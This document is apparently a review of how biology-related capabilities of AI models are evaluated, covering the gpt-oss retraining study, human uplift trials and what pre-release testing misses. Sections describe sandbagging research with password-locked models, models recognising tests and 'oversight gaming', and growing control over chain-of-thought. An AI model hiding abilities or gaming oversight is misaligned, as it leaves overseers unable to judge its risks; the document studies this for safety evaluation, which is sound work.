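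Retraining raised many of the biology scores, mostly because the model stopped refusing and used the browser. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored about 0% because it always refused, while the retrained version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. Retraining barely helped in cybersecurity, where gpt-oss had never refused the test tasks and seldom gained anything from browsing. Much of the large apparent gain in biological skill was therefore ability that the refusals had hidden.

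After retraining, gpt-oss still scored below the experts' 54% on ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find faults in laboratory protocols. The researchers had noticed this weakness early and added training material aimed at it.

Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3, which OpenAI had judged below High. In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss scored one point better on tacit knowledge and worse on everything else. On SecureBio's four tests, the two models scored about the same on average.

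The comparison with other open-weight models was closer. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable, but only equalled Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and was slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. On the long-form questions, it was within the margin of error of both models and of Qwen3 Thinking. It had a statistically significant lead over all three only on TroubleshootingBench, where the released version had that lead too. On SecureBio's tests, it was about 3 to 5 points ahead of a DeepSeek model with browsing.

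OpenAI did not give the rival models the same training, which would probably have raised their worst-case scores. The study therefore probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to existing risk. That supports OpenAI's view that releasing it would add little, but it also means that the study underestimates how dangerous open-weight models as a group had already become. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could still push open-weight models past a threshold.

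### More attempts and unused methods

The researchers also tested whether gpt-oss would do better with majority voting, in which the model answers a question many times and its most common answer counts as final. Voting made no difference on the tacit-knowledge test.

Voting helps only if the right answer is already the model's most common one. Suppose each question has two options, and the model picks the right one 60% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. Taking the majority answer from five independent attempts raises its success rate to 68% on the first half and lowers it to 32% on the second, so the average stays at 50%. Voting makes the model's answers more consistent but doesn't add knowledge. Wallace and colleagues concluded that voting was not an effective technique, but they showed this for only one multiple-choice biology test. Longer reasoning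 or rechecking the evidence might still help.

Wallace and colleagues name several other ways they may have fallen short of the worst case. Their biology training set was fairly small and did not cover every skill, and their supporting software was simple. Restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out might also have raised scores, although their comparison with o4-mini suggested this would not be an easy gain. In the 2026 conference version of the study, they say the results led them to believe the "net new harm" from the release is limited. That is a reasonable reading of the comparison with other models, but a study that stops short of the worst case cannot establish how much harm is possible.

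### METR's review of the study

OpenAI asked outside experts to check its method before release. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang submitted 22 recommendations in total. In response, OpenAI added training data, replaced an outdated virology test and introduced a protocol test that the model could not have seen in training. It also tried stronger scaffolds.

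METR made 17 of the recommendations. Seven were about better elicitation and six about additional tests. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17. METR's table lists eight as implemented and one more as partly addressed.

One of METR's main concerns was ProtocolQA, the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which the earlier model o3 had not beaten the experts' baseline. METR therefore thought this test could be especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High, and asked for extra checks on it. An earlier version of the test turned out to have overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and retested every model. Scores on the earlier version were therefore not lower bounds, and without the fix gpt-oss would have seemed closer to expert level than it was.

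OpenAI only partly addressed the recommendation to publish clear criteria for High. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. It said the decision was holistic and also considered threat models and safeguards. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close gpt-oss came to High, or whether a further gain of 5 or 10 points from better elicitation would have changed the rating.

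METR's review was narrow. OpenAI wanted recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether the company should release the model. It was also not asked to consider what would happen if, say, a biology start-up with more resources retrained the model heavily and released the new version. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it did remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published study.

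### Testing elicitation on known abilities

When testers fail to raise a model's score, they may have reached its limit or used the wrong method. Researchers can tell these apart by hiding an ability in a model, so they know in advance what good elicitation should recover.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, 2024) studied models trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few high-quality examples often restored the full ability without the password, and could also restore other hidden abilities that the examples did not cover. But the method may be unreliable when nobody can supply good examples, such as when the model is better at the task than any human. This is becoming a practical problem in biology, where leading models already outscore experts on several tests.

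Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, some of which hid abilities, and another team had to work out which ones. Prompting was unreliable. Further training on the task being tested restored full performance in every model that hid abilities, even with a single correct example. Training the models not to refuse, or training them on different tasks, did not restore it.

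A helpful-only model can therefore still have a large elicitation gap. Removing refusals does not necessarily recover an ability that is hidden for another reason. Some of the models that were hiding nothing also improved after training on the task. This made the investigators' work harder because the improvement looked like evidence of concealment, but it also shows that ordinary models can have an elicitation gap.

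Taylor and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Abilities that researchers hide on purpose may be easier to recover than ones a model comes to hide in some other way. The tests had clear right answers, unlike many real tasks. The models that hid abilities in the final round also came from the same 70-billion-parameter model, so the results can't show how model sizes differ. Elicitation methods are even less mature for biological AI models, and Wei and colleagues describe elicitation for open-weight biological models as underexplored.

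*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures how much training it takes to bring out an ability a model already has. Adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement gained from further training all the parameters, and adjusting between thousands and tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 10,000 is about 0.00014% of the total.

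According to *Bits That Count*, bringing out an ability a model already has requires orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to perform equally well from scratch, and sometimes takes only a single example. A developer could use this to judge what a model already knew. If very little training greatly raises its biology score, the knowledge was probably there before.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) found a similar pattern in a 27-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. Training 5% of the adapter's parameters was enough to bring out an existing tendency to express distress, but new habits, such as answering in Greek, needed at least 25%. These are styles of behaviour, and it is unclear whether the method would work as well for technical knowledge.

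### Does the gap depend on model size?

No published study settles whether small models have larger elicitation gaps than large ones in biology. To find out, researchers would have to put the same serious effort into eliciting several sizes of model from one family. OpenAI could have compared the 20-billion- and 120-billion-parameter versions of gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues focused on the larger one because it was more capable. The smaller one would probably score lower after the same training, but they did not show by how much.

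Evidence from other fields is mixed. *PRIME* (2026) tested models of different sizes on algorithmic problems. Each doubling in size added about 7.8 percentage points to the score with basic prompts, but about 3.1 with better prompts. With the better prompts, a 12-billion-parameter model scored 88.2%, compared with 89.5% for a 27-billion-parameter model. The smaller models gained more from better prompting, though this may be partly a ceiling effect, since models that already score well have less room to improve.

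*Technical Report* (2025), which describes training models to write code in the programming language Q, found instead that reinforcement learning usually lowered the success rate of the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), while larger models improved significantly. A very small model may lack the basic skills that this kind of training builds on.

The biology results from earlier sections are just as mixed. On BioStudyBench, data and tools raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 44 points, the cheaper GPT-6 Luna's by 51 and Qwen3.8 27B's by 32. Astra reached almost 95%, so it had little room to gain more, but that does not explain why Qwen gained so much less than Luna from the same starting score. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, reasoning mode added about 13 points to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3's score and 15 to the 32-billion-parameter version's. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities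 in Language Models* found one pattern that held across model sizes, but it concerns the share of a gap that a given amount of training recovers, not how large the gap is.

Whether extra testing effort helps small or large models more probably depends on why a model is falling short. Tools can supply facts that a small model could not store, so they may help it more than a large one. Longer reasoning helps only if the model can find and correct its mistakes, so it may help a large model more. Refusals depend mostly on how the developer trained each model, and could cause tests to underestimate a model of either size by any amount.

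An evaluator therefore cannot add a standard correction to a small model's score, and has to elicit that model's abilities directly. Small models are also cheaper to work on. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a budget that pays for one round of further training on a 70-billion-parameter model would pay for ten on a 7-billion-parameter model. An attacker would have the same advantage, so an evaluator who spends less on the small model because it seems less dangerous may miss most of its ability.

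## Trials with human participants

Elicitation experiments rely on skilled testers, but OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 concern people with only basic training. These people may ask poor questions, miss mistakes in the answers, or lack the practical skill to follow good advice, so researchers have to watch them use a model to find out how much it helps them.

### How an uplift trial works

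Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define human uplift studies as those that use randomised controlled trials or similar methods to measure how access to AI affects people's performance. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to either a group that can use the model or a control group that has only ordinary resources. If people chose their own group, the keenest or most skilled might all pick the AI. With enough participants, random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups.

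The control group usually has internet access. Anthropic allows this in its trials because the internet is the easiest alternative for most people to get. The trial then measures what the model adds to a search engine. Before the trial starts, the researchers choose an outcome measure, such as the share of participants who complete a task, and register it so that they cannot later pick whichever result looks best.

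Suppose each group has 100 people, and 10% of the control group and 15% of the AI group complete the task. The measured uplift is 5 percentage points, but another set of volunteers would have produced a different figure. To show this uncertainty, researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from about −4 to +14 points. The method produces an interval that contains the true value in about 95% of trials.

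The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. But the interval also includes a gain of 14 points, which would more than double the success rate, so the trial has not shown that the model makes no difference. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 2 to 8 points and the result would be significant.

### A trial in a real laboratory

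*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, calls it the largest and longest of its kind.

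Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group with access to AI and the internet, and 76 to a group with access to the internet alone. The AI group could use any of the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand.

The five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. For each task, participants got a goal and an equipped laboratory but no instructions. They could try as often as they liked. The people who judged their samples did not know which group the samples came from.

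The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it. Some of the success rates below are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
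| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though the difference in growing cells came close. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, which is a significant difference. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of all 153, because the people who kept attending may have differed between the groups. With several tasks and two ways of counting participants, one result could also reach significance by chance. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

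Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. At 21 of these steps, the share of participants who completed the step was larger in the AI group than in the control group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones. A separate statistical model of how far participants progressed estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task.

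The researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial because few people had completed the tasks.

### What the trial can rule out

The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core set. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents forecast 12% without AI and 27% with it, which was lower than the researchers had planned for but still far too high.

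The interval for the main outcome excludes a gain as large as the forecasters' 15 points. But when success is this rare, a gain of a few points can be a large proportional increase. The interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). For the internet group, doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%.

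A real project would be harder than the trial in some ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they never combined the tasks into one continuous project. But someone with a serious purpose could spend more than eight weeks on it and get more practice with AI. Models have also improved since the trial. By July 2026, the best VCT score was about ten points higher than that of o3, one of the models used in the trial.

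In reflections published by METR (2026), someone who helped run the trial reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the results. That was a reasonable response to evidence about mid-2025 models.

A smaller laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared ChatGPT o1 with the internet alone on a shorter task with harmless bacteria. It tested ten novices and found a slight advantage for AI that was not statistically significant.

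### Large gains on written tasks

The results were very different when novices worked at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and others, tested 57 novices on tasks from eight benchmarks. Ten, mostly from the arts and social sciences, answered questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without AI, usually on one long task. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for many of the questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

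After statistical adjustment, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but those figures are odds ratios. Accuracy rose to about three and a half times its level without AI.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (virology troubleshooting) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
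| HPCT (work with pathogens) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| MBCT (general laboratory methods) | – | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| Best result on a programming task | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

On the last task, AI made no significant difference, probably because both groups received the scientific paper that explained the method. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on tests such as VCT, so the comparison is probably biased in the novices' favor.

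The models often did better alone than with novices using them. On MBCT, they scored 49.2% alone and 25.3% with novices. But novices with AI beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, 27.8% to 21.1%. A few participants had found the exact questions online, which may explain part of that lead.

All the question-and-answer results come from the same ten people, and participants knew when they had AI, which could have affected how hard they tried. But the gains on VCT and HPCT are so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to account for them.

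### How both results can be true

A novice can get full marks on a written test by copying the model's answer without understanding it, but in a laboratory the novice has to turn that answer into physical actions and notice when something has gone wrong. Participants in both of Hong's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique should look like.

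The core set also required success at every task, so help with one might not help a participant complete the set. AI seemed most useful for growing cells, which more than half of the internet group managed without it. Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Only 12 of the 77 people in the AI group completed the DNA task, so at most 12 could have completed the core set, however much AI helped them grow cells.

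How people used the models also mattered. Experts write most benchmark questions, using precise terms and including the relevant details. A novice may not know which details to mention, and may not recognise a wrong answer. In Hong's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify a problem. Yet people who uploaded more images or used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells. It is unclear how much participants would have benefited from better training.

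Zhang's results show that AI can give novices much better written answers, but Hong's suggest that much of this advantage was lost when novices tried to complete an experiment. A model that performs at expert level on a written test may therefore give a beginner far less than expert-level help in the laboratory. This loss probably varies from person to person, so the same model could be more useful to someone with laboratory skills.

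### Anthropic's planning trial

AI companies have run few such trials themselves. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet, and the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, and the trial included no laboratory work.

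| Group | Average score | Uplift over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic considered the risk acceptable up to an uplift of 2.8 times and significant at 5 times or more. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic thought it was close enough that it could not rule out a need for ASL-3 protections. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect plan would have scored only four times as high, and no model could have reached the 5-times threshold.

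The ratio is also very sensitive to the control group's score. With the score for Opus 4 held at 63%, the uplift falls from 5.3 times to 1.7 times as the control group's score rises across its range, from 12% to 38%. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, and a better plan is not necessarily more likely to succeed if one fatal mistake remains. Anthropic also regards text-based trials as much weaker evidence than a real attempt would be.

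### Trials with experts

Trials with novices provide little evidence about thresholds for expert teams, such as CB-2. METR expects expert trials to be substantially harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and the work needs closer oversight.

Trials with experts have so far tested written work. OpenAI ran one in 2024 with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts who used GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those who did not, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. In 2026, Anthropic found that biologists with PhDs wrote significantly better plans with its models than with the internet alone, though graders thought even the best plans were not fully workable. As of mid-2026, nobody had published a trial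 that measured how much AI helped experts with laboratory work.

### What the trials say about model size

None of these trials compared models of different stated sizes. Hong's participants could switch between models, and new ones became available during the trial. Zhang's participants could also choose their models, and only 11% of them used Claude Opus 4 when it became available partway through. If people who chose a larger model had done better, the reason might have been that they had more experience with AI.

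Anthropic's trial comes closest to testing the effect of model size because it scored two models from the same family separately. Opus 4, the more capable and expensive model, gave more uplift than Sonnet 4. But Anthropic does not publish their parameter counts, and the models may differ in training as well as size. The groups were also very small. If the ± figures are 95% margins, the 95% interval for the 21-point gap between the models runs from about 4 to 38 points. If they are standard errors, it runs from about −12 to 54, and chance could explain the whole gap.

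These trials therefore cannot identify a size above which models become dangerous. A trial designed to do so would use open-weight models from one family that differ in size but were trained on the same text in the same way. Researchers would randomly assign novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a small, medium or large model, and give every group the same tools, training and time. They would elicit each model's capabilities with equal care and use versions that do not refuse. The tasks would be harmless, and graders would record how many steps each participant completed as well as whether they finished.

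Someone would also have to decide in advance how much uplift counts as dangerous. Anthropic applied its lines of 2.8 and 5 times to scores for written plans, and a laboratory trial might need a different one. Suppose the line is 10 percentage points, and the trial gives these results:

| Model | Uplift in points | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | −3 to 7 | Below the line |
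| Medium | 9 | 3 to 15 | Unclear |
| Large | 18 | 11 to 25 | Above the line |

The threshold for this family would then lie between the small model and the large one. Narrowing that range would require testing more model sizes or recruiting more participants.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than Hong's. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, it would need about 410 people per group, or 1,640 across four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 12.3%. For an easier task such as growing cells, detecting a rise from 55% to 69%, roughly the difference Hong saw, would take about 185 people per group.

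Hong's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR points out that most of the costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward. But dividing the same volunteers among more models would make each comparison less precise, so a trial of model size would need more volunteers.

METR suggests running large trials of several models at once, perhaps twice a year, alongside quicker tests for each release. That could work for a closed model, because its developer can tighten safeguards after a worrying result. For an open-weight model, the result would have to come before release. The result would also apply only to the model family tested, since newer small models can outperform much larger old ones.

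## What testing before release can miss

Tests before a release last days or weeks, but people may use the model for years afterwards. Testers can miss a dangerous ability because they did not test for it, because the model showed it too rarely, because the model behaved differently under test, or because the ability arose only after release. Solving one of these problems does little to solve the others. Running a virology test ten times as often, for example, cannot reveal what a model could do with software that does not exist yet.

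### Abilities nobody tested

Outside testers usually have little time with a model. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. SecureBio reports running the later version at least ten times on each of four sets of questions, and on two sets of longer tasks that required software. Three of its scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours questioning the models by hand.

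That is roughly seven hours per scientist, and refusals limited what each one could learn. OpenAI had switched off the filters that screen conversations, but the models still declined many requests. Two of the three scientists found it hard to establish how much the models knew about their virology specialities. In an exercise on designing proteins with biological AI models, refusals left too few complete attempts to draw firm conclusions.

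On several tasks, GPT-5.5 declined and then offered an alternative that included part of the solution. Counting every refusal as a failure, or leaving refusals out of the average, would miss this help. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards, so it remained uncertain how well they would hold.

Later tests gave SecureBio better access. Its scientists could question a helpful-only version of the model for the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a longer assessment with several versions of the model, including a helpful-only one. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later.

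OpenAI changed the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra while SecureBio, an outside tester, was still evaluating the model. One benchmark measures whether a model will help someone evade the screening of DNA orders. With the filters off, the first version refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier models had refused them all. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. However, SecureBio received the updated versions only a week before its final report was due.

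SecureBio found no clear jump in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capability. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, but did worse than earlier models on general molecular biology and rare expert knowledge.

Developers often give smaller models less attention. GPT-5 came in several sizes, including "mini" and "nano" versions, but OpenAI focused its system card on the two main models and put results for the others in an appendix. Anthropic tested its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 more lightly than its larger models.

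Readers cannot always tell how thorough a developer's tests were. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' spring 2025 reports against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and found transparency still limited in some areas.

### OpenAI's new biology tests

OpenAI has tried to widen what its tests cover as it prepares for models that might reach its Critical threshold, which concerns experts and novel threats. It held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to work out where an attacker would most need help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the main bottlenecks as creative ideas, novel design, laboratory assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. Exam questions cover creative ideas and laboratory automation especially poorly.

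OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, has separate sections for High capability tests, Critical capability tests and additional assessments. Turner quotes the card's descriptions of several new tests.

| Test | What it measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Bio-Probe | Whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support | Only 21 results |
| EUREKA-Bench | Whether the model can develop new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology | No laboratory work |
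| Sequitur Research's automation test | How much of a multi-week laboratory project the model can carry out alone | Simulated laboratory, and no agreed danger level |
| Open-ended expert probing | Whether the model offers sensitive or novel ideas about biological threats | Two experts, and unpublished findings |

The results in Bio-Probe came from seven academics, who obtained them in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet shared them publicly. A model could not have learned the answers from published papers, so the test measures scientific judgement more than memory. However, the test has only 21 results, so its scores are imprecise. If a model correctly predicted whether the hypothesis would hold in 14 of the 21 cases (67%), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 83%, so the model could be no better than a coin toss. Results from the same academic may also resemble one another, which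 would increase the uncertainty.

EUREKA-Bench scores a method's accuracy and its novelty separately. A model can score well on accuracy by reusing a standard method, or on novelty by proposing an original method that does not work. OpenAI included the test because scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate, and a fixed list of questions cannot cover those.

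In Sequitur's test, GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan changes to the DNA of three benign organisms, operate simulated instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, without guidance once a run had started. The simulated facility was advanced and well equipped. OpenAI does not yet have even a rough threshold for a worrying result, so scores can show progress between models but not whether a model is dangerous.

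For the expert probing, OpenAI invited two leading specialists in pandemic science to question a helpful-only version of the model in a secure setting. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist looking for dangerous ideas. They concluded that the model was weak at supplying such ideas and that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in novel ways.

This is useful evidence against the worry that a beginner could get a new and dangerous idea by asking a vague question. It is weaker evidence about the Critical threshold, because an expert would ask more precise questions and could develop a half-formed answer. OpenAI withheld the details because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas. That is a good reason, but without the details other scientists can't check the conclusion.

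### Abilities that appear rarely

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can fail a task many times and then succeed. Suppose testers set a model the same task 60 times and it always fails. If its true success rate is p and the tries are independent, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)^60

After 60 tries without a success, testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 5%, but they cannot say that it is zero. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this upper limit at about 3/n after n tries without a success. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 tries, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

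The table shows how likely testers are to see no successes at all.

| True success rate | 10 tries | 60 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 55% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% | 37% |

SecureBio's tests often run each question ten times. That is enough to estimate a model's average score across a benchmark, but it would usually miss something the model does once in a hundred tries on a particular question. World-Class Biology has 96 questions, so ten runs produce 960 answers, but only ten for each question.

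More tries help only if they vary the conditions that affect success. If a task requires a search tool and the testers did not provide one, 1,000 failures are no more informative than one. More tries also produce more grading errors. A grader that wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers would report about ten successes in 1,000 tries from a model that never succeeded, so someone has to check rare reported successes by hand.

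The danger of a rare ability depends on whether the user can recognise a success. Someone who makes 300 attempts with a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 95% chance of getting at least one good answer. A programmer can run each answer and keep one that works. In biology, checking an answer may take weeks of laboratory work, and a novice may not know which of the 300 answers are right. Rare success is therefore usually less useful in biology than in programming, though the difference shrinks if software can do some of the checking.

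Tests can also make small models look safer than they are, because a small model may succeed too rarely for testers to see it. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model succeeds at a task in 20% of tries and a 7-billion-parameter model in 1%. If testers give each model ten tries, they have an 89% chance of seeing the large model succeed at least once, but only a 10% chance of seeing the small one do so. They would probably conclude that only the large model has the ability.

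The small model also uses about a tenth of the compute for an answer of the same length. With the compute needed for one try with the large model, a user could make ten with the small one and have almost a 10% chance of at least one success. If the user can recognise a good answer, the 20-fold difference in success rate becomes twofold for the same inference compute.

### Models that recognise a test

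A model may behave differently under test than in ordinary use, though testers usually assume it does not. The published signs of this come from tests of conduct, such as whether a model respects security limits, not from tests of biology.

OpenAI looks for these signs in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The GPT-6 Astra card uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. If the model then acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the result, OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming". A few days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in all settings.

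*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, reports that OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Both are flagship models, so the comparison does not show whether smaller models recognise tests less often.

Such counts probably underestimate the problem because they include only what a model writes down. GPT-6 Astra tended to write less reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often left it almost empty. It was also much better at controlling its reasoning when asked, for example by avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought ran to about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Reasoning that does not mention a test is now weaker evidence that the model has not recognised one.

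It is unclear how much a model's ability to recognise tests affects its scores on biology benchmarks. A factual question has the same correct answer whether or not it is part of a test, so recognising the test does not necessarily change the score. It could lower the score if the model refuses more often because it suspects that someone is checking its caution, or raise it if the model answers more freely because the question looks like a harmless exam. OpenAI warns that deliberate underperformance can be hard to distinguish from a real lack of ability.

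Mowshowitz is worried about test awareness in the biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra, but says his worry is a general one and doesn't come from specific scores. The model did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests for High capability and made a little progress overall on the tests for Critical capability. Neither result shows that test awareness lowered a score. Ordinary variation, refusals or changes in training could explain the small decline equally well.

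### What changes after release

Testers examine a model with particular tools, software and settings, all of which can change after release while the parameters stay the same. For example, OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026, and by 29 September it had added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent that works for days can attempt projects that an hour-long test would not reveal.

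Users may also get better answers than the testers did by using more inference compute. For example, OpenAI offered the main GPT-5 reasoning model with a "pro" setting that used additional computation in parallel, and users could build their own version of it. As computation becomes cheaper, more people can afford to do this.

New tools are especially important in biology because a language model can operate specialised biological models. In ReproBAIT, one of SecureBio's tests, a model must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers that describe it. The helpful-only GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9% and 106.6% on different tasks and exceeded the published baselines in some cases. A model may therefore be able to build new tools from papers published after its release. Tests that give it only the tools available at the time cannot measure what it will do with better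 ones.

Further training changes the model itself, so test results for a general model may not apply to a version with extra biological training. That version needs separate tests. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues raised many biology scores by retraining the model and giving it a browser. Developers also make specialised models for science. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a life sciences model, has its own sections on protocol troubleshooting, virology and other biological tests.

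Closed and open-weight models differ in how much control the developer keeps.

| Change after release | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| New tools or agent software | Users can add their own, but the developer can monitor requests | Users can add anything, and the developer sees nothing |
| More inference compute | The developer can set limits | The only limit is the user's hardware and budget |
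| Retraining | Users need the developer's permission and systems | Anyone with the skills and equipment can do it |
| A newly discovered danger | The developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model | Existing copies keep working |

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can combine it with tools released several years later, even if the developer has withdrawn the model. Small models are the easiest to copy, run and retrain, so more people could use an ability that the original tests missed.

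### Margins and repeated tests

One response is to require stronger safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. This leaves room for errors in the test and for improvements after release. Google's alert thresholds work this way, as did Anthropic's earlier buffer for a sixfold scale-up.

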